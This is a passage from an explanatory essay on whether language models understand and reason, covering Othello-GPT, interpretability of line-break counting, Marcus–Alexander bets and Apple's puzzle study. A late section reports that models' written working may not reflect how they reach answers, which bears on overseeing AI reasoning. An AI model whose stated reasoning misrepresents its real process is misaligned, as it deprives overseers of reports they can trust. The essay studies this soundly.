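Alexander gave an early rationalist answer in February 2019, in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was a pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander asked readers to imagine plagiarists of increasing skill. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the next changes a few words, and a better one changes the whole structure. The best keeps only the idea, which he understands well enough to express however he likes, and nobody would call the result plagiarism.

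The underlying argument is that knowledge about the world can lower a model's loss. Take the text "She left the ice cream in a hot car, and an hour later it was". A model that has learned only which words occur near "ice cream" gives some probability to "frozen". A model that has learned what heat does gives nearly all the probability to "melted", and the same knowledge helps it predict text about candles, snowmen and butter. Training therefore favours such knowledge wherever it improves predictions. But training also favours any shortcut that works, as Niven and Kao's results show, so the argument is a reason to look for such knowledge in a model but doesn't establish that it is there.

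In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Janus distinguished a language model from the characters in the text it generates. The same model can continue an article by a physicist or a rant by someone who thinks the earth is flat. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared them to the laws of physics and the objects that obey those laws. If a model continues the rant with a false claim, it has predicted the text well, and the mistake belongs to the character. People who ask whether "it" understands physics therefore need to specify whether they mean the model or the character.

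Someone could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the character. That explanation is convincing only if another prompt gets the right answer from the same model. It is also weaker now than in 2022, because companies train their models to produce one helpful assistant and reward it for being correct.

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He was responding to people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. Suppose somebody picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them, and types "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has seen "8,633 =" has to find the factors. If it knows only that the next number is one of the 21 two-digit primes, and treats them as equally likely, its loss on that number is ln 21,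 or about 3.0. If it can factor, its loss is close to zero. A scientific paper is a more realistic example, because its authors copied their results from an experiment, while the model has to predict them.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the training task doesn't become trivial once a model is as clever as the people who wrote its training text. He didn't expect models to factor large numbers, and a model can go on forever without reducing that part of its loss. So the argument removes one supposed limit on models' abilities, but it is little help in judging how capable a particular model has become.

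### A job or a species

Kelsey Piper argued in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that predicting internet text is only one stage of training and that today's models are nothing like what that stage produces. Her commenters replied that the later stages were just layers on top of a predictor. Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks the commenters were confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

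He sets out similar levels for people and for AI:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which want a profitable product |
| Learning | The brain predicts what the senses will report next | Training adjusts the model to predict the next token |
| Result | A model of the world, and ordinary thinking | Probably a model of the world too |

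Alexander thinks a model trained to predict the next token isn't necessarily looking up which tokens tend to follow which. He points out that evolution built brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a child learns that three plus three is six partly because this predicts what her teacher will say next, but she isn't predicting her teacher's words when she adds.

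He admits that his favourite comparison is slightly off, because "You're just a reproduction machine" refers to the designer level, while "it's just a next-token predictor" refers to the learning level. The proper comparison would be with a brain that learns by predicting its sensory input. That depends on predictive coding, an influential theory, though neuroscientists still argue about how much of the brain it explains.

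The analogy has other gaps. A finished language model still predicts tokens, whereas a person who is speaking isn't predicting what she is about to hear. Alexander can accept this difference, since he calls prediction the model's job. A more serious problem is that a process that selects for one thing can produce rich thinking or hardly any. Evolution produced ticks as well as humans, so knowing only the process isn't enough to tell how much thinking it has produced.

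His argument works against people who think that prediction can never lead to thought. Bender and Koller, in their octopus example, object instead to what the system has to predict. A child predicts how a cup will feel and checks by touching it, while a model in its first stage of training predicts descriptions of cups. Two systems could therefore learn by the same method even if only one of them had ever had contact with the thing it was learning about.

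### A board inside the model

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any opposing discs they trap. In late 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, now known as Othello-GPT, on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4". Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to name a legal next move about 99.99% of the time.

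To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the model. It still made almost no illegal moves in games with that opening. They then trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. A powerful enough probe can work out the answer on its own, so they also trained one on an untrained copy of the model, and it was wrong about 26% of the time.

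The model might have contained this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers so that the probe would read one disc as flipped, then checked which moves the model treated as legal. Measured against the altered board, the model's list of legal moves had on average about 2.7 errors without the change and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

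The researcher Neel Nanda soon found that the model mostly recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a much simpler probe could recover the whole board.

Later work made the result look messier. Researchers reported on LessWrong in 2024 that the model seemed to work out the board using many small rules, each applying to a few squares and situations. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on records of taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions nearly all the time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy in one test fell to 67%. The street map implied by the models' routes contained roads that don't exist, so a model can evidently predict well from an inaccurate map as long as nothing unusual happens.

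### Counting letters it can't see

Othello-GPT only played Othello. Alexander's main example is a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers examined a more ordinary skill in one of the company's Claude models. When text has lines of fixed width, the model has to predict where each line breaks. Suppose each line holds 50 characters, the current one has 44, and the next word is "beautiful". With the space before it, the word needs ten characters and only six are left, so the next token should be a line break.

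This is harder for a model than it sounds, because it receives tokens that aren't labelled with their lengths, and it never sees a page. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions, and it represents the line's width on a similar curve. Some of its components rotate one curve against the other so that they match up when the end of the line is near. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. When the researchers interfered with the part of the model's activity that encoded the count, its predictions of line breaks changed.

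They could also make the model miscount by putting two @ signs in the text, apparently because the same symbols mark positions in records of changes to computer code. The model had a real method for counting, but it had weaknesses that a person's method wouldn't have.

Both studies are strong evidence against the idea that such models hold only statistics about which forms go together. Alexander points out that a line break is itself a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction, and the model still did it with something like arithmetic. The 2021 claim that language models have no model of the world is wrong as a blanket statement. Whether a model also has a good internal picture of medicine or office politics is a separate question for each, and nobody has studied most subjects as closely as Othello.

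Neither study settles whether a model's words refer to anything. Suppose two people play Othello with lamps that glow red or blue instead of discs. Their lists of moves would be the same as in a game with discs, and so would the model that learned from them, so nothing inside the model makes it a model of discs rather than lamps. Ordinary text has much more detail, such as that the discs are made of plastic, but Bender could still ask whether the model's word "plastic" refers to anything.

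People can talk about things they have never encountered. Philosophers often explain how someone today can refer to Napoleon, for example, by a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who met him. A language model's "Napoleon" refers to him if learning from human text is enough to join that chain, but it may not if joining requires an intention to talk about the same man. Probing the model's internals won't settle which of these theories is right.

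The studies also don't test whether a model experiences anything. Alexander says if Claude is conscious, it doesn't think about its curves, just as people never think about the equally strange shapes neuroscientists have found in the brain's system for tracking location.

### An engineer picks the orangutan

Some people who know the community well remain unconvinced. In 2025 an engineer with a degree in applied mathematics posted *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?* on The Motte, a forum that grew out of discussions of Slate Star Codex. He said that discussing AI with rationalists was like looking for people interested in space flight and finding a Star Trek fan club.

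He defines intelligence as the ability to take in new information and change in response. An orangutan that waits for the zookeeper to leave before forcing a lock has more of it than a moth at a window. Language models, he argues, turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers, whose directions show how words relate. "True" and "false" may point in different directions, but those directions don't identify which statements are true. A model would represent "Mary has 2 children" and "Mary has 1024 children" almost identically. He also says that a chatbot loses track of the position in a chess game after a few moves and loses to a program from the 1970s.

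A commenter who has worked on deep learning replied rudely that arithmetic on word vectors is far too crude an account of how these models behave. He cited a study of a small model that had learned number puzzles, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7. The researchers found that disabling as few as three of its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, could stop it from checking its own answers. Other work he cited found directions related to truth in models' internal activations, and shifting a model's activations along them improved its recall of facts.

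The commenter has the stronger argument. The vectors the engineer describes are mainly a model's input, and most of the computation happens afterwards. His claim that numbers can't matter to a language model is hard to reconcile with the line-break study, and Othello-GPT kept track of a board from moves alone. But the engineer makes a good point about truth, which is that the sentence "Donald Trump is the 47th President" would have the same vector if Trump had lost the election. A model can learn who won only from what people wrote about the election or by looking it up, and it has few ways to detect false reports.

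He also argues that a model is mostly fixed once it has been trained. It can respond to new information in a conversation, but its parameters don't change, so it can't go on learning for years as an orangutan does. That limits what models can do, whether or not they understand what they have already learned.

### A library catalogue that writes back

In March 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in the journal *Science* that people should think of large models as a cultural and social technology, not mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, the models let people use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and libraries do.

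Shalizi (2025) argues in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that a language model estimates the distribution of texts people have put online, and that a prompt selects which part of the distribution to sample from. When someone uses a chatbot to write a job application letter, the system connects them with the hundreds or thousands of people who wrote such letters before. Shalizi says that models have no beliefs or desires and less of a goal than a thermostat has, and that telling one to act as an agent only produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent.

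Janus and Shalizi both think that a prompt picks out a character and that the model isn't the character. Janus concludes that the model must contain whatever it takes to simulate characters, while Shalizi concludes that nobody is there. Shalizi says that his argument doesn't depend on what is inside the models. That is true of his claim that they pass on human culture. But he also says that they aren't reasoning systems, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without looking at how they get their answers.

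In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) explains what this group considers the most important limit of language models: a model trained on text gets the results of other people's experiments but can't easily run its own. Children learn how things work by trying them, and they are better than language models at discovering new causes and effects. Farrell therefore expects models to be better at transmitting and recombining knowledge than at discovering it.

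This is a stronger argument than the octopus argument because it implies what models should be bad at. It has also become easier to test, because agents can now run code, see it fail, and try something else. That gives them feedback beyond human-written text, though from a computer rather than a chemistry experiment. A language model could also be a cultural technology and still contain a world model, just as an encyclopedia transmits culture and contains maps.

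### Without the word "understand"

The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (Manheim, 2026) argues that the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" has survived because nobody defined it clearly. Researchers have refuted some readings of the claim, but others are still valid. Singal's *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* praises the post as a model of saying what one means before arguing.

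In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to describing software with verbs like "think" and "understand". They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers were naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Yudkowsky's advice to taboo a disputed word is very similar, but rationalists use the exercise to find something to test, while Bender tends to want the word avoided.

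If Ana and Ben stop using "understand" and "meaning", Ben can no longer say that a model merely predicts, and Ana can no longer say that it obviously gets the point. They will still disagree about reference and experience, where they need a theory more than a measurement. They can put the rest as questions that somebody could answer:

- When a text describes a situation, does the model's internal state keep track of it, and does changing that state change the output to match? For Othello boards and line lengths, it does.
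- How far does the internal picture hold up when something unusual happens, like a closed street? The answer varies between models, and good ordinary performance doesn't guarantee it.
- Does a model adjust what it writes to what a particular reader knows and doesn't know? Researchers could change one fact about the reader and see whether the right part of the answer changes.
- Can a model tell when a common claim in its training text is false, and does it use that information when it answers?
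- Given a device that no text describes, can a model work out how it operates by experimenting, and how many tries does it need compared with a child?

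## What do a model's mistakes show about its ability to reason?

People who doubt that language models can reason often point to mistakes that no child would make. Their opponents tend to reply that someone worded the question badly, or that the next model will get it right. A mistake is good evidence against a model only if a model that could reason would probably have avoided it.

### When a failure counts

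In 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, was getting poems and parodies out of GPT-3 while other people were posting its failures. He found that he could often get a good answer by asking differently, and concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling means generating text by repeatedly picking a token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Gwern compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. A child who dislikes the psychologist or is still learning the language can easily get a low score, but hardly anyone gets a high score by accident.

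It was especially easy to make GPT-3 fail because it continued text and had little training in answering questions. If someone asked how many eyes a horse has, it might continue as if the question began a knock-knock joke. Gwern thought critics should rule out four other explanations before blaming the model's abilities. The text might be too long for the model to process, the prompt might be poor, the tokens might hide letters or digits it needed, or the random choice of words might have produced a bad answer.

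Taken literally, the maxim is too strong. As in Ana's multiplication test, a failure should lower her confidence, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose she starts at 50% that a model can solve some kind of puzzle. On a careless prompt, a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time, and one without it would fail 95% of the time. After one failure she should be at

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

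If she had written a careful prompt that an able model would fail only 5% of the time, the same failure would have lowered her confidence in the model's ability to 5%.

Gwern himself accepted some failures as evidence of a real limitation. He tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of working out whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The probabilities it gave the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added. A model that had partly learned the task would have given the right answer a higher probability, so this was good evidence that GPT-3 was learning nothing from the examples.

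Successes can mislead too. Gwern's test was whether any prompt works, but if a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, ten prompts will produce at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. A model may also have memorised the answer. Gwern couldn't get GPT-3 to write a new version of "Jabberwocky" because it kept returning to Lewis Carroll's original, even when he added lines in which the sword bounced off the monster.

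A prompt that fixes one failure can cause others. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a prompt that let GPT-3 reject nonsense questions by replying "Yo be real". GPT-3 sometimes gave that reply to sensible questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. The fairest test therefore uses new questions and a prompt that nobody adjusts after seeing the answers.

### Two trophies and a third

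In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple sentences that GPT-2 had finished badly. When he wrote about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one story, someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

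In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander reports running many of these prompts through a newer version of GPT-3, along with similar examples of his own in case OpenAI had fixed Marcus's by hand. The new version got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strict he was, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. He thought some of the remaining mistakes were the fault of bad questions. For example, the model had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but English speakers in New Jersey don't usually describe themselves as fluent in English. When he asked what the first language of someone from Trenton was likely to be, its answer was English.

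Alexander saw this as a cycle in which somebody releases a model, Marcus finds things it can't do and says they require real intelligence, and a bigger model does them a year or two later. He expected the cycle to continue, but said this didn't prove Marcus wrong. A better version of ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, could also correct every fault people found in the last one and still have nothing like human intelligence.

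Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, but thought the general problems remained, such as poor reasoning about physical objects and about what people would do. He suspected that the fixed examples might have been in the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. He complained that OpenAI had promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 and never followed up, so they had relied on favours from strangers and tested only about 150 examples. According to Gwern, Marcus and Davis had screened their questions using a text-adventure game built on GPT-3, and when another researcher gave the failed questions directly to GPT-3, it solved half of them.

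Davis found a real flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong. Suppose two equally good models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. The old one misses 40 out of 100. If Alexander gives just those 40 to the new one, it gets about 24 right, which looks like a big improvement. But the new model would also miss about 24 of the 60 questions the old one got right, and Alexander's test leaves those out. When Davis ran the whole set, he found a much smaller improvement, and the new model did worse on some questions.

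People had found that GPT-3 did better on some tests if they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Davis also tried this method, and it failed on his first attempt. His prompt said that Sally's cow had died the day before and asked when the cow would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, and the steps in its output were that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

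### A bet that Alexander turned down

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed with Marcus about what the failures would mean. GPT-2, with about a billion parameters, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, with about 100 billion, reasoned noticeably better. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible". He didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a still larger model would fail.

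Marcus thought the AIs lacked a model of the world. Alexander replied that people don't have a perfect one either. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He doubted that she was missing a part of the brain that adults have. He also described interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man said that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen.

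One child is a tiny sample, and the peasant may have been able to answer the question but refused to, as Gwern's maxim would suggest. Still, the comparison weakens the argument that a system that makes silly mistakes must lack an entire faculty. It doesn't show that the model and the child make their mistakes for the same reason.

In an essay for Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker separated the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 works from the question of whether engineers can get better AI by making such models bigger. He thought people don't think that way, partly because GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, or 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. He also doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the last. He added that an aeroplane can outdo a bird without working like one, so failures that count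 against GPT-3 as a theory of the mind may be weak evidence of how useful its successors will be.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson answered with an imaginary AI that thinks exactly like Einstein but a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", and that thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments. Aaronson also noticed that Marcus and Alexander disagreed less than they seemed to, since their probabilities for 2030 differed only modestly. One of Alexander's was a 66% chance that, before 2030, a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning.

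Alexander was right that mistakes like these would mostly go away. Four years later, he reported that GPT-4 could add up the trophies and that GPT-5 could solve much harder problems. He also quoted Pinker complaining in 2023 that models at the time couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon.

Marcus's broader claim is harder to judge. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who appears to be Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't cure bad reasoning or invented facts, and that this still seems true. AI companies also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and gave models tools such as search and code. Marcus's 2022 essay explicitly made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems, and a program that runs code is arguably a symbolic system. Alexander had given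 only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another change of paradigm. So the improvement since then is good evidence against expecting AI to stall, but poor evidence about what larger models would have achieved without these additions.

The bet on GPT-4 would have taught them little, because almost any model fails if people try enough prompts. With 150 attempts, a critic has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in a model that is right 98% of the time:

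1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

A critic looking for a failure would almost certainly find one in a model that is right 60% of the time. Marcus and Alexander could have learned more by recording how many attempts it took to find each failure. Marcus came close to suggesting this when he said that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring mistakes per attempt.

### Five pictures for a hundred dollars

Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn compositionality, which means getting the relations between the parts of a scene right as well as the parts themselves. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought a system would need a real model of the world to solve this problem.

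They agreed on five prompts, among them a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 they would use the best model available to generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. Gwern would judge any dispute.

Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory in September 2022. Google's Imagen blocked requests for pictures of people, so Scott Alexander asked for robots instead. He judged that it had succeeded on three of the five prompts, counting one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat. Readers objected, and staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI reviewed the pictures and accepted only the cat in a top hat. Alexander then withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

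In January 2024 Surge AI checked again, and DALL-E 3 got two out of five. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would pass by the end of 2023, which would earn a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters correctly expected models to improve, but they underestimated how long it would take to satisfy a strict judge.

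Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on 1 June 2025, each on the first attempt, and that Gwern agreed Alexander had won. He accepted a rather orange ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The terms had been generous to Alexander, and GPT-4o did much better than they required. A model that got each image right only 15% of the time would produce at least one correct image in ten for about 80% of prompts, and Alexander would win the bet about 94% of the time. The rule tested whether a model could draw such scenes at all, which is the question Gwern's maxim is about, not how reliably it could draw them.

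In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but did not accept the conclusion he drew from it. Marcus argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have got into the training data, and that companies can train a model on many variations of a known problem. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

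But he also gave it a new prompt about a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and it drew that correctly. Leaked prompts can't easily explain this success. Alexander had also found its limits with a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and carrying on its shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once. GPT-4o seems to have learned to combine a few parts in new ways, but less accurately as prompts include more parts or stranger ones.

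### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models made the old examples look dated. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published an attempt to test them more systematically. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
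- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but couldn't see its reasoning. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts for each puzzle at each size, using a program to check every move.

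On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more. Close to the difficulty at which they failed completely, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct method didn't help.

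Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks" and that extra thinking helps them only up to a fundamental limit. Marcus promoted the paper as strong support for what he had argued for years.

### How long is the answer?

To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a player first has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

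M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes one move, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. If it takes about ten tokens to write down a move, the lengths are:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model could barely write out the answer for 12 discs and could not for 13. Even at three tokens a move, 15 discs would need more than 98,000. A score of zero on those puzzles is not evidence about the model's reasoning, because the answer doesn't fit within the limit.

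A researcher who repeated part of the experiment made this point in a long reply on LessWrong, and also looked at what the models had written. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, explained the correct method, and then gave a wrong answer without working through the steps. The models wrote less as the puzzles got harder because they were no longer attempting the full solution. The researcher thought skipping it was rather good judgement, and guessed that the habit came from training on maths and programming problems, where carrying out hundreds of steps by hand is rarely a good idea.

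The reply also claimed that some of the river puzzles had no solution. For the larger groups, the paper describes a boat with three places, and it is impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat that size. A reader then pointed to the paper's appendix, which suggests that its writers may have known this and used a bigger boat. The researcher agreed that, if so, the puzzles were solvable and the paper was somewhat better than the reply had suggested.

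The researcher also argued that the results, even if sound, wouldn't show that models can't reason. The same models can write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, and can explain why it works. The researcher would write a program too, and admitted that they would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand. People rely on rules of thumb learned from experience, so a model that does the same may still be able to reason. It is more useful to ask how far its rules of thumb carry over to new problems. The researcher wanted critics to show that a limitation affects the things people hope or fear AI will do, and to explain why further work wouldn't remove it.

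### What the length objection doesn't explain

The token limit doesn't explain why Claude gave up at nine discs, where the answer would have taken only about 5,000 tokens. It also doesn't apply to checker jumping, where the number of moves grows much more slowly. A puzzle with n pieces of each colour takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even ten of each need only 120. The finding that ordinary models do as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles still stands, because those answers are short.

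Occasional errors could explain some of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one wrong move ruins the answer. It would solve a five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time, and a nine-disc puzzle, which takes 511, only 0.6% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden breakdown, even though the model's accuracy per move hadn't changed. The sample was also small. A model with a 2% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts about 60% of the time.

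The hardest result to explain away is that Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. In the LessWrong reply, the researcher pointed out that the tower needs only one simple procedure, while the river puzzle requires a search through many possibilities. That is a fair answer, but the researcher also noticed that the models did much better on the river puzzle when it was called "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", its names on the internet. Since the rules are the same under any name, the models were partly remembering a solution, which is probably better evidence for Apple's sceptical view than any result on long towers.

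The researcher said that giving the models a method didn't help because they already knew it and had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues would largely agree, since they say the models are bad at exact computation. The two sides differ mostly over whether to call this a failure of reasoning. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University got similar results, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people want AI to apply a procedure reliably, whatever they call it.

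All the models in Apple's study are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta in July 2026 that the results were wrong, that they came from a quirk in how companies trained those models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. OpenAI makes those newer models, and Bubeck gave no measurements in the article. His claim about them would be easy to check by rerunning the four puzzles under unfamiliar names, at sizes whose answers fit within the models' output limit.

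### High scores on familiar tests

Critics can also question a model's successes. A model overfits a benchmark when it learns things that raise its score on the test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. The simplest cause is that the questions and answers are in the training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions and can solve half of the others. It scores 30 + 35 = 65, although it would score only 50 on 100 new questions. Developers can produce a similar effect without including the test questions in the training data, by training the model on thousands of problems that closely resemble them.

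Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils that AI companies use as a benchmark, than on the 2024 one. People did better on the 2025 contest, which suggests that it was easier. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training, since those had been on the internet for longer. The researchers call this only a possibility, and the two groups of pupils may have differed, but this is the right kind of comparison for testing whether models have seen the problems before.

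Models can also get the right answers by methods that won't work on other problems. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Niven and Kao found similar behavior in BERT in 2019, so the problem has persisted across several generations of models.

Overfitting is a good reason to distrust the exact size of a gain on a well-known test, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing has improved. Two AI systems earned gold-medal scores on previously unpublished problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and no model could have memorised a solution to a research problem that mathematicians hadn't solved. A developer might still train a model so heavily on contest maths that it does well on new contest problems but badly on other tasks, such as planning a building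 project. Testing it on more contest problems wouldn't reveal this weakness.

### Is the written working the real working?

The steps a reasoning model writes before its answer may be another kind of evidence, but Quanta Magazine describes several reasons for doubt. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study, researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could sometimes work in place of written steps. A group from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30–60% of the steps in some leading open models had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions, and removing half of them barely reduced accuracy.

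Kambhampati thinks the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps they write out to a person's mumbling to jog their memory, which can be almost any words that bring the answer to mind. On this account, models have improved most at maths and programming because companies can check answers in those subjects and reward whatever text tends to come before a correct one.

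A researcher on LessWrong noticed that Claude sometimes gave the correct solution to Apple's river puzzle even though its written working had never reached that solution. Anyone who read only the final answer would have credited the model with solving the puzzle.

But a model whose written working is misleading may still be reasoning in ways its text doesn't show. When Claude predicts a line break, it counts characters by a method that never appears in its text. People, too, give tidy explanations for conclusions they reached in some other way. The studies also often used small or open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that the results may not apply to the newest systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw working of their reasoning models. In 2026, for example, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the reasoning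 behind its solution to a well-known geometry problem.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written working by changing a step. If a model has written that 7 × 8 is 56, a researcher can replace 56 with 54 and let it continue. If the final answer changes to match, it depended at least partly on that step. If the model corrects the error, it can at least check a multiplication. If it gives the same answer without mentioning the error, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

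This may not matter much to a mathematician, who can check a proof however the model found it. Mitchell worries about questions where nobody can check the answer and people have to judge it by the reasons the model gives. A doctor who reads a model's explanation for a diagnosis wants to know whether the symptoms it lists are the ones that produced the diagnosis. If they aren't, the explanation won't help the doctor notice when the diagnosis is wrong.

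## Why do some rationalists doubt that language models will become generally intelligent?

Marcus and Apple's researchers criticised language models from outside the community, but some rationalists also doubt that these models will ever become AGI. These rationalists still think that somebody will build AGI and that it may kill everyone. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, doesn't see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, but he guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance do.

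### What depends on the answer

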